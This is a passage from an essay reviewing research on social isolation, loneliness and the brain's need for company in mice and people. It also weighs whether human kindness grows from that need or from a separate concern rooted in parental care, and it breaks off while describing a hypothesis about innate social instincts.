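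Stijovic and colleagues suggest that low energy could be part of a homeostatic response to a lack of company. That would be an odd way to correct the shortage, since tired people are less inclined to start a conversation. Perhaps the body just uses more energy when a person is alone. *Social Physiology* reports that people's bodies reacted less strongly to a cold room and to an electric shock when they had company. If this explains the tiredness, then company helps to regulate the body, which is a different claim from the homeostatic one that the brain regulates how much company a person gets.

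The Vienna team also studied 87 adults in Austria, Italy and Germany, who answered short questionnaires on their phones during the spring lockdown of 2020. The team compared days when a person reported no social interaction with days when they reported at least one. Energy was lower on the isolated days only among people who lived alone or were especially sociable. People felt lonelier on those days but wanted less contact, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

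This doesn't refute social homeostasis, because people partly choose whether to see anyone. Someone who wants to be left alone will have more days without company, and someone who feels tired may cancel a call. But it means we can't assume that the rise in craving seen in the laboratory also happens in daily life.

Lasting loneliness may also work differently from a single day of isolation. In the 2020 study, people who were generally lonelier reported less craving after isolation and had a weaker midbrain response to social pictures. If social need works like hunger, it might be expected to grow with a longer shortage, but these people also responded less to food on the ordinary day, so they may be less responsive to rewards in general. The review *Away from the herd* describes one study that found weaker reward responses to pleasant social pictures in lonely people, and another in which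 lonelier people responded more strongly to seeing loved ones.

### Adolescents, rewards and online contact

Tomova's next experiment involved 40 adolescents aged 16 to 19 in Cambridge. They took a set of tests on a first visit and again after each of two sessions alone, which lasted three and a half to four hours. In one session they had no contact with anyone. In the other they could use their phones and laptops, and they spent almost half the time in contact with others, mostly by text message.

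*Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* (Towner, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adolescents became lonelier in both sessions, but their craving for company was lower than on the first visit. The researchers had expected it to rise. Four hours may be too short for craving to build up, but it was long enough for loneliness, so the two don't always rise together. This fits poorly with Cacioppo's idea that loneliness works like hunger.

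*Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether isolation also makes people keener on other rewards. Participants could press a button rapidly to earn points worth two pence each, and a win also brought up pictures of either people or landscapes. The team had planned to count how often participants accepted the offer, but too many accepted nearly every time, so it measured how quickly they decided instead. They decided faster after total isolation than on the first visit or after isolation with devices, even when the pictures were of landscapes. The difference between the two isolation sessions was especially marked for large rewards that came with pictures of people.

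Isolation may therefore increase the appetite for rewards in general, and especially for social ones. This fits poorly with the narrowing that the adult scans suggested. People might be making up for missing company with other rewards, which would be compatible with a social need. Or a few dull hours might make any reward more attractive, though changes in boredom did not predict the faster decisions, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Evidence from mice is also mixed. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that mice ate more during a short isolation, whereas the isolated mice in Dulac's laboratory lost weight.

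In a second test, participants had to work out which of two slot machines paid out more often, and the better machine changed every seven turns. After total isolation, they were quicker to abandon the previously better machine at the first change. Rodents reared in isolation tend instead to stick with a choice that is no longer rewarded. The results therefore match the rodent findings only in part, although *The developing adolescent brain*, a later review, describes the adolescents' heightened sensitivity to reward as replicating them. In daily life, isolation may not affect reward learning in this way. *Daily Social Isolation Maps Onto Distinctive Features of Anhedonic Behavior* found no significant link, over four days, between how isolated people were and how strongly they came to favour the more often rewarded answer in a laboratory task.

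Online contact reduced some effects of isolation but not others. With their devices, the adolescents felt less lonely and less bored than in total isolation, and they made decisions about rewards no faster than on the first visit. But their positive mood fell just as much as in total isolation. Towner and colleagues also taught them that one coloured shape sometimes came with a harsh metallic screech. After both kinds of isolation, participants found that shape more unpleasant and more worrying than on the first visit, and having their devices made no significant difference.

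Since the ordinary visit always came first, comparisons with it could partly reflect practice or familiarity with the tests. The researchers looked for such effects and found none, but the design can't fully rule them out. The comparison between the two isolation sessions is safer because their order varied. It supports the claims that total isolation increases reward seeking and that text messages relieve loneliness. If people have something like a detector for company, it can apparently respond to text messages. Mice got no such relief from hearing and smelling their cagemates through a divider.

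### What people and mice can each show

The adolescents' results show why it helps to be able to ask people how they feel. People can rate loneliness, boredom and craving separately, and the ratings sometimes diverge in ways the hypothesis didn't predict. People can also report whether a phone call helped.

Researchers can't use optogenetics on volunteers, so the human scans can't show that midbrain activity causes craving. Volunteers have also agreed to be alone and know roughly when the isolation will end, which may make it easier to bear.

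In mouse experiments, researchers also observe the animals after they are reunited. The human experiments used ratings, pictures and computer tasks, with no reported measure of how much company people sought afterwards or how much was enough. Measuring this would be fairly easy and would test whether people show social satiety as well as social need.

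## The case that the comparison with hunger goes too far

A furry tunnel can satisfy some of a mouse's need for company, much as saccharin can reward an animal without feeding it. But an animal that eats only saccharin runs short of energy, and its hormones soon reflect this. It is harder to say what the mouse in the tunnel still lacks, which is one reason to doubt that the need for company works like hunger.

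### Nothing in the body runs low

Hunger protects the body's store of energy, but nobody has found an equivalent store for social contact. If touch is the brain's only source of information about companions, the brain can't tell a cagemate from a furry tunnel, and the tunnel would meet the need just as fully. It might then be more accurate to say that mice regulate soft touch rather than company.

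Liu and colleagues think touch plays the role in the need for company that signals from the blood play in hunger and thirst. They also have some evidence that isolated mice want the touch itself. Isolation made mice choose the cloth tunnel more often but did not change the share of crossing time they spent in it. If the mice had wanted warmth or shelter, that share might have changed too.

A homeostatic system also doesn't have to regulate a substance. Neuroscientists treat sleep as a homeostatic need, although a tired animal hasn't run out of anything it could eat or drink. The need for company may be more like the need for sleep than the need for food.

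This reply preserves the idea of homeostasis but weakens the parallel with hunger. A control system needs a signal that changes with deprivation and relief. Touch seems to provide one in FVB mice, but it can't be the only such signal across species, since text messages relieved loneliness in adolescents. Liu's team left a cloth tunnel in the cage for one day, and a longer experiment could show whether mice regulate touch or company. If mice still showed little rebound after a week with the tunnel, touch would seem to be enough. If the rebound returned, something else in the brain must register that the companions are missing.

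### A set point that may move

A homeostatic drive can level off, as the rebound in Liu's mice did after five days. But long isolation sometimes makes animals less sociable, which is harder to explain, because mice that go short of food for two weeks don't start avoiding it. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that prolonged isolation increases avoidance and antisocial behaviour, and it links solitary confinement in people to aggression and loss of emotional control.

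Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state*, kept eight male mice alone for two weeks and compared them with eight that lived in groups. Only the isolated males attacked a submissive intruder. They approached an unfamiliar mouse sooner but spent less time with it. They also stayed frozen after a threat had passed, such as a dark disc that expanded overhead like an approaching predator. The team found none of these changes in mice kept alone for just 24 hours.

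Two weeks of isolation also increased the activity of a gene called *Tac2* in several brain regions. The gene makes neurokinin B, a molecule that neurons use to signal to each other. A drug that blocks its receptor greatly reduced the aggression when the team gave it just before testing, and prevented it when they gave it daily during isolation. The team also reported, without publishing the data, that mice given daily doses could rejoin their old cagemates peacefully, whereas untreated mice attacked theirs. The researchers could make group-housed mice aggressive too, but only by simultaneously increasing *Tac2* and activating the neurons that use it.

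One reply is that long isolation adds a second process to the social need. The drug also shortened freezing in mice that had received electric shocks, so neurokinin B seems to be part of a general response to stress. An isolated male might still need company but be too wary or aggressive to benefit from it. Similarly, the brain's own opioids may help make company rewarding, and *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* suggests that constant vigilance after long isolation might prevent them from responding when company returns.

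Another reply is that long isolation changes the set point, or the range of contact that an animal tolerates. Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2025) call this range the "dynamic range" and offer the idea as a framework for experiments. How experience calibrates the circuits is one of the open questions they list.

Under the formula for a homeostatic drive, a lower set point could turn company from a reward into a punishment. Suppose the set point is 10, isolation has lowered the level of contact to 2, and a reunion raises it to 7. The drive falls from 64 to 9, so the reward is 55. If long isolation has lowered the set point to 3, the same reunion raises the drive from 1 to 16, and the reward is −15. A short visit that raised the level only to 3 would still give a small reward of 1.

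A movable set point fits the isolated males' quick approach and early loss of interest. It does not explain why they stayed frozen after a threat had passed, which supports the idea of a second process. The larger problem is that a movable set point can explain both seeking and avoidance after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to estimate the set point from one set of behaviours and use it to predict another, such as how long an isolated mouse will welcome a visitor.

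Long isolation doesn't always turn mice against company, either. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) found that female mice still spent more time investigating a visitor after 17 days alone than before isolation. Zelikowsky's behavioural tests used males, so the difference between the two studies' results may be due to sex as much as to the length of isolation. The set point is still the least developed part of the hypothesis, but aggression in isolated males doesn't refute it.

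### Boredom, arousal and stress

A mouse alone in a cage has little to do, so it may seek out a returning cagemate because it is bored. Isolation also made adolescents keener on rewards that didn't involve people. Liu's test with a plastic tube does little to rule out boredom, because even a bored mouse might ignore a tube.

The tunnel experiment is better evidence against boredom. The mice spent about as much time with bare tunnels as with furry ones, but only the furry ones reduced the social rebound. Boredom should also strengthen the preference for strangers over familiar cagemates, but isolation weakened it. Zhao's isolated females investigated strangers more than group-housed females did, but they had no cagemate to choose instead.

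General arousal is harder to rule out, especially for the dopamine neurons of the dorsal raphe. Zelikowsky and colleagues point out that a later study attributed a broader role in arousal to these neurons. If activating them makes a mouse more alert to anything important, the mouse will look more sociable in a test where the most important thing present is another mouse. The evidence that the preoptic neurons are specific to company is stronger, although the control tests used only four mice.

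Researchers disagree about whether isolation raises stress hormones. *Stress Varies Along the Social Density Continuum* reports that long isolation doesn't appear to raise one such hormone, corticosterone, in the blood of rodents, and that one study found it had fallen. *The (un-)Social Brain in Isolation* treats isolation as a chronic stressor that keeps stress hormones high. The two reviews may draw on different experiments, and the first notes that the effect seems to differ between the sexes.

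Liu's anxiety tests were small, so they could have missed a moderate effect. But physical restraint, which is stressful, did not activate the isolation neurons. Stress is therefore unlikely to explain a rebound after a few days alone, though it is a much better explanation for the changes in Zelikowsky's males after two weeks.

### Gaps in the evidence from cells

In Liu's study, silencing the reunion neurons did not enlarge the rebound. The behavioural experiments used only adult females, and mice of the widely used C57 strain showed no preference for soft cloth. The number of isolation neurons increased with the size of the rebound only in FVB mice, though in both strains the neurons were more active when the rebound was larger.

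Some of these gaps matter less than others. The females rebounded equally strongly at different stages of their reproductive cycle, so fluctuating sex hormones probably don't explain the effect. Switching the isolation neurons on or off had similar effects in both strains. The study by Zhao and colleagues is a harder problem, because it tested cells in the same part of the brain and got a less clear result.

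Zhao's team kept C57 females alone for three days and then put an unfamiliar female in the cage for half an hour. The isolated females investigated the visitor more than group-housed ones did, and the pairs made more ultrasonic calls. Eleven of the 13 isolated females also mounted the visitor, while none of the 12 group-housed females did. Neurons make a protein called Fos after a burst of activity. The encounter increased the number of neurons containing Fos in the preoptic area, but only in the isolated females.

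The researchers used the same genetic system as Liu's team to label neurons that had been active around the encounter. In separate groups of mice, they then silenced these neurons with a drug, destroyed them, or switched them on with light.

| Experiment | Investigation | Ultrasonic calls | Mounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing the cells in 17 isolated females | Less | Fewer | Less |
| Destroying the cells in 15 isolated females | No reduction | No reduction | Less |
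| Switching on the cells in 9 group-housed females | More likely, and in longer bouts | More | Seen in only one female |
| Silencing the cells in 10 isolated males, with a female visitor | No clear change | No clear change | Less |

If the cells were essential for investigation and calling, destroying them should have had at least as much effect as silencing them. The destruction seems to have worked, since in the subset of females with the most effective labelling, Fos in the preoptic area was no higher after an encounter than without one.

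Zhao and colleagues consider two explanations. Sudden silencing might disturb other regions that control these behaviours directly. In rats, for example, temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted a learned reaching movement that survived the region's permanent removal. Alternatively, the brain might compensate for a permanent loss by using other circuits. The researchers favour compensation, partly because switching the cells on produced investigation and calls.

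Isolation also affected males differently. They investigated visitors of both sexes more, but they mounted more and the pairs called more only when the visitor was female. Fos in the preoptic area also rose only after meetings with females. Some of the apparent rebound in males may therefore be sexual. Even in isolated females, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour is friendly.

These results don't directly contradict Liu's account of social satiety. Silencing Zhao's cells reduced investigation, but silencing Liu's reunion neurons had no effect, so Zhao and colleagues think the two teams probably manipulated different cells. If so, some of the preoptic cells that are active in company promote more of it and others restrain it, which makes hunger's opposed pair a poor model for them.

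One of Zhao's control experiments is more worrying. The team labelled active preoptic neurons in five females that had been kept alone and had not met a visitor. These cells should have included some of Liu's isolation neurons, but silencing them later did not affect any of the three behaviours. Five mice are too few to settle the matter. The method also labelled any active neuron, while Liu's main experiments selected only excitatory ones, so the silenced cells might have included some with opposite effects. Still, the evidence that isolation neurons are necessary for social need would be more convincing if another laboratory repeated Liu's experiment with the same selection of cells, preferably in both sexes. Destroying the cells would be a further test, as it was for the AgRP neurons.

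### Learned or innate

Liu's mice lived with siblings for at least a week after weaning, and before that, company came with milk and warmth. Perhaps they had learned to want other mice because other mice had always accompanied good things.

Mice do learn some things about company, and they learn them best when young. In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019) housed mice with companions on one kind of bedding for a day and alone on another kind for a day, then measured whether the mice spent more time on the bedding from their day with company. Among males tested at 14 ages between 21 and 112 days, the preference was strongest at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and had disappeared by 98 days. Females followed a largely similar pattern.

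A critical period is a stage of development when the brain is especially open to a certain kind of experience. This one seems specific to social rewards, because mice learned to prefer a place associated with cocaine equally well at 42 and 98 days old. The team traced the change to the nucleus accumbens, where oxytocin weakens certain synapses in young mice but has much less effect in adults. A single dose of MDMA restored social reward learning in adults for at least two weeks, but not if the mice were alone when they received it.

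The experiment tested whether mice could learn to like a particular bedding because it went with company. An innate drive for company allows for that kind of learning, so the result doesn't show that mice learn to need company during this period. Liu's team also found that the rebound didn't depend on the mouse's age, although its paper doesn't compare the rebound with this kind of learning. The rebound and the bedding test probably measure different things.

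The differences between strains suggest a genetic influence. C57 mice with the mutation that blinds FVB mice rebounded no differently from other C57 mice, so that mutation is not the cause. Offspring of the two strains could see and rebounded more strongly than pure C57 mice. This suggests that other FVB genes are involved, although upbringing could contribute if FVB mothers treat their pups differently. Raising pups of each strain with mothers of the other would help separate the effects of genes and upbringing.

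Even a clear genetic effect on the strength of the need would not prove that its basic trigger is innate, since genes also affect how readily animals learn. Estimates of the heritability of loneliness don't prove it either. Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. If everyone had the same innate need for company, and only their circumstances made some people lonelier than others, the heritability of loneliness would be zero.

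Harlow's monkeys are better evidence against the idea that company is attractive only because it comes with food. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* explains that the infants preferred a soft dummy to a wire one that supplied milk. But the soft dummy was not a companion, and maternal deprivation did the infants largely irreversible harm. The attraction to soft touch is probably innate in these monkeys, while normal social behaviour also requires experience with others. In mice, there is more support for an innate need for company than for an entirely learned one, but the decisive experiment would require animals with very little early company, which might be abnormal in many other ways.

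### Animals that live alone

Every animal needs food, but many animals spend most of their lives alone. A tiger that rarely meets another tiger isn't obviously suffering from a lack of company. This counts against treating company as a basic requirement of animal life, like food.

Defenders of social homeostasis can reply that the set point varies. Knowable Magazine reports that the amount of company an animal needs may depend on its species and even on the individual. It adds that researchers have found social differences within species of birds, monkeys, fish and cockroaches. Liu and colleagues write that group life can offer benefits such as protection from predators, lower energy use and shared care of the young. Where these benefits are small, evolution might favour a low set point or no need for company.

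This is a sensible reply, but it makes the need for company an adaptation to a particular way of life. Researchers would also have to show that solitary animals have a weak version of the same system. Otherwise, saying that these animals have a low set point only restates that they live alone. Researchers could start by comparing the preoptic area in closely related social and solitary species. If the solitary species also had isolation neurons, and they stayed quiet when the animal was alone, that would suggest evolution had weakened a shared system. If the cells were as active as in the social species, they would be doing something other than tracking a need for company.

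## The view that kindness grows out of the need for company

A need for company wouldn't by itself make anyone kind. Someone could need other people the way a hungry person needs bread, without caring about their welfare. Anyone who thinks human kindness grows out of this need has to explain how needing people leads to wanting things to go well for them.

### The argument step by step

In its fullest form, the argument runs like this:

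1. Separation from others hurts, and company soothes the hurt.
2. Other people can withdraw their company, so keeping it requires their goodwill.
3. People therefore learn to please others, cooperate and follow the group's norms.
4. With time, they come to value for its own sake what they first did as a means of keeping company.
5. Concern for others therefore grows out of the need for company.

The claim that separation hurts has the best support, from experiments on both mice and people. It is also plausible that people learn to behave well to keep their friends, since a child who snatches toys soon has nobody to play with. But a child who shares only for that reason is like a shopkeeper who treats customers well only to keep their business. The argument explains kindness only if people come to value treating others well for its own sake.

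In *Philosophical Anthropology, Ethics, and Love*, the philosopher Early (2017) comes close to defending the whole argument. He thinks morality grows naturally from people's desire to form and keep bonds so that they won't be alone. He draws on John Bowlby's attachment theory, which describes the bond between children and their caregivers, and on Harlow's experiments with monkeys, which he takes to show that love is a more basic motive than hunger.

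By love, Early means a responsive exchange in which both partners feel that they matter and aren't alone. This helps the argument, because people can't have such an exchange with someone they ignore. But each person's need is still to feel that they themselves matter. A charming, attentive person might get that feeling from a partner without caring much about the partner's welfare. Baumeister and Leary's account has the same gap, because they suggested that mutual concern is desirable but not essential to belonging.

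Early draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who, on Early's reading, traced moral judgement to a feeling of ease or unease that arises mainly through sympathy, the capacity to feel for ourselves what someone else is feeling. But sympathy gives even people who have all the company they want a reason to mind a stranger's pain. If the argument needs sympathy as well as the need for company, sympathy may explain most of the kindness.

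Early also thinks the need for company is dangerous, because people naturally meet it by dividing the world into "us" and "them". A few close friends can satisfy it, and it then gives people no reason to care about outsiders. He wants people to notice this tendency and work against it, as some religious communities try to do. So even on his account, the need produces concern for insiders, which people have to extend to outsiders deliberately.

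### Need, attachment or parental care

Charles Darwin gave an older account in *The Descent of Man* (1871), which *The Neurobiology and Development of Human Morality in Light of Evolution* presents in Loye's paraphrase. In this account, social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy for them and do things for them. Once it can recall and compare past actions, it feels dissatisfied or even miserable about any instinct it did not satisfy. Language then lets the community express how each member ought to act for the public good, and habit strengthens the social instinct and sympathy.

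In Darwin's version, pleasure in company and sympathy are both present from the start. He doesn't derive sympathy from the pleasure, so his account doesn't require kindness to begin as a means to company and later become an end in itself. His explanation of remorse fits either motive. A man who has insulted a friend may be miserable because the friend no longer visits or because the friend is hurt, and only the second reason shows concern for the friend.

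Baumeister and Leary start from the need to belong, Early from attachment, and Darwin from several social instincts, including the parental one. The neuroscientist Kumi Kuroda gives parental care a larger role. In *Parental Brain Through Time*, she, Fukumitsu and other colleagues discuss the hypothesis that group living, empathy and altruism among adults emerged mainly as extra support for growing offspring. On this view, these traits used a brain circuit that mammals already had for maternal care.

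Mammals cared for their young first, and adults' attraction to and concern for one another both developed from that care. This order nearly reverses the anchoring argument. It fits comparisons between species fairly well. Every mammal mother feeds her infants, whether or not her species lives in groups. Adult orangutans spend much of their time alone, yet a mother nurses her young for about six years, so care for the young can apparently exist without much need for adult company. Fukumitsu, Kaneko and colleagues (2022) write in *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors* that complex bonds among adults occur only in species with extensive parental care, such as mammals and the group of insects that includes ants and bees. Such bonds therefore seem to require a history of care.

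Parental care could also help to explain kindness because it isn't limited to kin. Kuroda and colleagues note that animal parents don't recognise their relatives precisely. Signals from a small, distressed animal put the parent's brain into a caring state, so animals often care for young that aren't their own, sometimes of another species. A system that responds more to distress than to kinship might also respond to a friend or a stranger.

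### One receptor for pups and cagemates

Kuroda's laboratory at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, has found neural evidence for a link between care and company. The evidence comes from the central part of the medial preoptic area, which partly overlaps the nucleus where Liu's team found isolation and reunion neurons. RIKEN's *Why moms take risks to protect their infants* (2021) reports that the team examined 20 candidate genes in mice caring for pups and found that the gene for the calcitonin receptor best matched the active neurons. In the brain, this receptor responds to amylin, a hormone that also restrains appetite.

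*Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area enables risk-taking maternal care* (Yoshihara, Tokita and colleagues, 2021) reports that female mice left pups scattered around the cage after the researchers silenced the neurons that carry this receptor. Even mothers did this, and many pups could not survive without the researchers' help. Activating the neurons stopped virgin males from killing pups.

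To test how much a mouse would risk for a pup, the team also placed pups on the arms of a raised maze, which mice find somewhat frightening. Virgin females that retrieved pups in their own cage refused to do so on the maze, while mothers always retrieved them. When the researchers cut the receptor level by about half, even mothers hesitated and took much longer. Kuroda told RIKEN that the extra receptor in mothers acts like a push to care for pups, which suppresses self-interest and the tendency to avoid risk. The test doesn't separate the urge to care for pups from the desire for company, so a mother might still fetch her pups partly for their company.

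While studying maternal care, the laboratory noticed that living conditions strongly affected amylin in female mice. After two days alone, the number of preoptic neurons making amylin RNA had halved, and by the sixth day Fukumitsu and colleagues could detect none. The number recovered gradually once the mice had company again. Restraining mice did not change the number, and giving isolated mice a running wheel, new objects or tasty food did not restore it. A mouse in a mesh compartment inside the group's cage also lost its amylin, although it could see, hear and smell the others and touch them a little.

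To study how mice seek company, the researchers separated one female mouse from three cagemates with a partition that had barred windows. She bit at the window frames far more than a mouse with nobody on the other side did, which the team interpreted as an attempt to reach the others. After about an hour and a half, separated mice often sat hunched up, typically with their eyes closed.

Ten mice then received a virus that reduced the receptor in the central preoptic area by about three quarters. They bit the partition less than ten control mice did. When the team reunited them with their cagemates two days later, they made less contact in the first minutes but huddled normally over the following hours. Amylin itself seems to matter more for seeking company than for contact once the mice are together. Activating the amylin neurons made six mice bite the partition more, while mice without the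 amylin gene bit it less but made normal contact when reunited.

The receptor neurons became active when mice were reunited, but not when they pressed together under bright light, which frightens them. Fukumitsu and colleagues therefore distinguish friendly contact from gathering for safety, and connect the friendly kind with parental care. This is the most suggestive part of their evidence, because an animal that huddles behind its neighbours to avoid a predator also needs them, but that kind of need seems a poor foundation for kindness.

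Fukumitsu, Yoshihara and colleagues later recorded from the neurons in living mice (*In vivo recording from calcitonin receptor-expressing neurons in the medial preoptic area*, 2025). The neurons became active when a mouse initiated contact with another adult female but not when she passively received it. New food and nesting material did not activate them. Retrieving a pup activated them more strongly than contact with an adult did.

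### What a shared cell type proves

The evidence shows that one type of receptor in one small region affects both maternal care and the search for company, but not that the same cells are involved in both. Fukumitsu and colleagues made their 2025 recordings with fibre photometry, which adds together the light from many neurons, so one set of cells could respond to pups and another to adults.

Neurons that share a receptor don't necessarily share a function. In *Role of Calcr expressing neurons in the medial amygdala in social contact*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, the team halved the number of neurons with the receptor in part of the medial amygdala, another region that helps control social behaviour. The treated mice had slightly more contact at reunion than the controls. Even in the preoptic area, some neurons with the receptor excite their targets and others inhibit them.

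The cells that best fit the idea of a need for company may be different from Kuroda's receptor neurons. Liu and colleagues identified the isolation and reunion neurons by other genes, and those cells responded quite differently to a pup and to a returning cagemate. Unlike hunger cells, Kuroda's neurons also become active when company returns, not while it is lacking.

The loss of amylin is even harder to reconcile with the comparison to hunger. Fukumitsu and colleagues suggest that it might spare an isolated mouse a useless search for company. If so, the drive to seek company should have faded by about the sixth day of isolation, but the rebound in Liu's mice grew until the fifth day and did not disappear after that. The difference could be due to the strain of mouse, since Fukumitsu's behavioural tests used BALB/c mice, which had one of the weakest rebounds in Liu's experiments.

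The strongest evidence against a shared root comes from marmosets, small monkeys that live in families and share the work of carrying infants. Kurachi, Shinozuka and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors*, temporarily inactivated the central preoptic area in 15 marmosets with infant siblings and gave each one access to an infant. The older siblings took longer to pick the infant up and carried it less, and those that did carry it rejected it more often. But in the family cage, their contact with parents and other siblings did not change. In four marmosets, a drug that blocks oxytocin's action in the same region reduced contact with the family without any gross effect on infant care.

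Kurachi and colleagues conclude that the siblings' contact with their family may come from a different motive than infant care. This bears on the argument about people because marmosets are primates and share infant care much as we do. But the evidence for separate motives is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because inactivation clearly reduced care only when a sibling was alone with an infant. In the family cage, where the team measured contact, it did not significantly reduce carrying unless the researchers excluded one animal that had spent most of a session in a huddle. The marmosets also had plenty of company before the tests. In mice, the receptor mattered most just after separation and in the first minutes of reunion, so a test without isolation could have missed its effect.

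Even if every neuron served both parental care and the search for company, that overlap would not show which gave rise to the other. The search for company may have come to use a circuit that first served parental care, as Kuroda's group suspects. If so, the overlap would support the view that kindness grew out of parental care, and the need for company would have grown out of it too.

### From wanting company to wanting a companion's good

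Suppose Anna's closest friend is offered her dream job on another continent. Anna's need for company gives her a reason to hope that her friend turns it down, while concern for her friend gives her a reason to hope that she takes it. Many people in Anna's position would feel both, but the anchoring argument has to explain how the need for company could produce the hope that her friend takes the job, when that same need is a reason to want her to stay.

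People sometimes come to value a means for its own sake. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may keep running long after losing it. But such a person learns to value the thing they practised. To keep her friends, Anna has practised remembering birthdays, keeping promises and being agreeable. If these became ends for her, she would be polite and reliable even when she had nothing to gain. That would be a real change, but it isn't the same as wanting her friends' good. The two can even conflict, because someone who values being agreeable for its own sake may never tell a friend that he drinks too much.

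A defender of this view could reply that caring about people is the best way to keep their company, since they tend to notice when someone is faking. This is probably true, but it only explains why concern would be useful. Anna can't make herself care about someone just by seeing that it would help her. Evolution might instead have produced concern by favouring people who cared about their companions. But then concern is a separate motive with its own genetic basis, and the need for company would help to explain only why it evolved.

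The need for company might also lead to kindness through its effects in childhood. *The Neurobiology and Development of Human Morality in Light of Evolution* argues that early care shapes the emotional systems on which empathy relies, so a distracted parent fosters different motives in a baby than a responsive one does. A child's need for company could then matter because it keeps the child close to someone who is kind. But the parent, rather than the need, would be the source of the kindness, and the parent's own concern would still need an explanation.

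Parental care seems to avoid this problem, because a mother doesn't look after her young to keep their goodwill, but some of what looks like concern may be a wish for quiet. Kurachi and colleagues cite a mouse study by Lecca and colleagues, which found that a pathway to the lateral habenula makes pups' distress calls unpleasant and so helps prompt virgin females to retrieve the pups. A mouse with only that motive would be just as satisfied if it could no longer hear the calls. The mothers who crossed the frightening maze may have wanted their pups to be safe, or they may just have found the calls harder to bear.

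The need for company could still play a smaller part in kindness. It might keep people near one another long enough to start caring about particular companions. It would then influence whom people care about, while their ability to care would come from a separate capacity for concern. If Anna stopped needing company, she would probably make fewer new friends, but she could still want her old friend to take the job.

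## The view that kindness rests on a separate concern for others

Anna could go on caring about her friend because wanting someone near is different from wanting them to be well. Having her friend in the next room would satisfy her need for company even if the friend were miserable. Her concern would be satisfied if the friend were happy, even on another continent.

The rival to the anchoring argument starts from this difference in what the two motives are directed at, and adds that different brain mechanisms produce them. The difference itself is fairly secure, because anyone can see it without knowing neuroscience. The claim about mechanisms is an empirical hypothesis, and the view could survive if it turned out to be partly wrong. The two motives could share some mechanisms and still be distinct, just as running and kicking are different activities that use the same leg muscles.

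### When helping costs company

The formula for a homeostatic drive can show how the two motives conflict. Suppose an animal has a set point of 10 for contact and is at level 4 when it finds a distressed companion shut in a box. If it opens the box, the companion soon leaves, and contact rises only to 6. If it leaves the box shut and sits beside it, contact rises to 9.

reward for freeing = (10 − 4)² − (10 − 6)² = 36 − 16 = 20

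reward for keeping = (10 − 4)² − (10 − 9)² = 36 − 1 = 35

An animal that wants only company will keep the box shut. Now suppose that freeing the companion also removes distress worth 25. Let *w* be the weight the animal gives to this relief, from 0 for indifference to 1 for caring about it as much as about its own. The animal opens the box only if

20 + 25*w* > 35

so *w* has to be above 0.6. An animal with a weight of 0.5 cares a good deal about its companion and still keeps it shut in.

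A lonelier animal needs more concern for its companion before it will open the box. If the animal starts at level 2 and contact rises by the same amounts as before, the rewards are 28 for freeing the companion and 55 for keeping it. The weight on the companion's relief must then exceed 1.08, so the animal must care more about that relief than about its own. If the animal starts at level 7, keeping the companion takes it past the set point. The rewards are then 8 for freeing and 5 for keeping, so even an animal with no concern for its companion opens the box.

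So in this model, the need for company works against kindness whenever being kind means losing company. The model also shows that a single act of help proves little about concern for others. An animal that has had enough company may free its companion without caring about it. A lonely animal would free its companion for purely selfish reasons if the companion then stayed around and was better company outside the box.

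### Care as a system of its own

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gave the best-known version of the claim that concern for others has its own brain machinery. He sorted the basic emotions of mammals into seven systems, and put separation distress in one and care in another. The distress system makes a lost infant cry, and the care system makes its mother respond. The two systems work together, but if Panksepp is right, kindness comes from the mother's care system, and the anchoring argument is wrong to trace it to the infant's need for company.

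The psychologist Stephanie Preston thinks the human urge to help strangers grew out of the way mothers retrieve their offspring. A mother rat that finds a pup outside the nest, for example, picks it up and carries it back. If Preston is right, the urge should be strongest when the stranger is helpless, in distress and needs help that can be given immediately. Her hypothesis resembles the one Kuroda and colleagues discuss, but it concerns helping rather than group life in general.

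Preston's account requires retrieving to be rewarding in itself. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that female rats will press a lever for access to pups, and can press more often for pups than for cocaine. The review also describes a long-standing model in which the medial preoptic area makes pups attractive by recruiting the dopamine system.

The social psychologist Daniel Batson studied what helpers ultimately want. He distinguished empathic concern, a feeling for someone in need, from personal distress, the discomfort of watching them suffer. A person can end personal distress by helping or by leaving. Batson therefore tested whether people would still help when they could easily leave, and those who felt strong empathic concern usually did. His critics have looked for subtler selfish motives, such as avoiding guilt.

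Jean Decety, a neuroscientist, distinguishes between sharing another person's feelings, understanding their point of view and caring about their welfare. A swindler may understand his victim's point of view perfectly without caring about her welfare. Like Preston, Decety traces concern for others' welfare to parental care.

Some of these four versions could be true even if others are false. Panksepp and Preston make claims about inherited brain systems, and experiments on rodents can support or undermine those claims. Batson's claim is about people's goals, and it could be true even if a single brain circuit served both the desire for company and concern for others.

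### How a brain might read another's feelings

All four versions must explain the mechanism by which an innate drive could respond to a friend's sadness. This is hard because people learn most of what they know, including the concept of a friend being sad, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent that concept.

Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, who came to the problem through AI safety, proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he has since revised as a preprint (2026). He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a part whose workings the genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate drives belong to the genetically specified part, and the hypothesis is about how the two parts communicate:

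1. Innate detectors respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a flag that means "thinking of a conspecific", a conspecific being a member of the same species.
2. Small learning circuits, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors, learn which thoughts tend to go with an innate reaction and begin to trigger the reaction themselves. This is why people can get jittery on hearing that there is a spider behind them. In the same way, the flag can come on at the thought of an absent friend.
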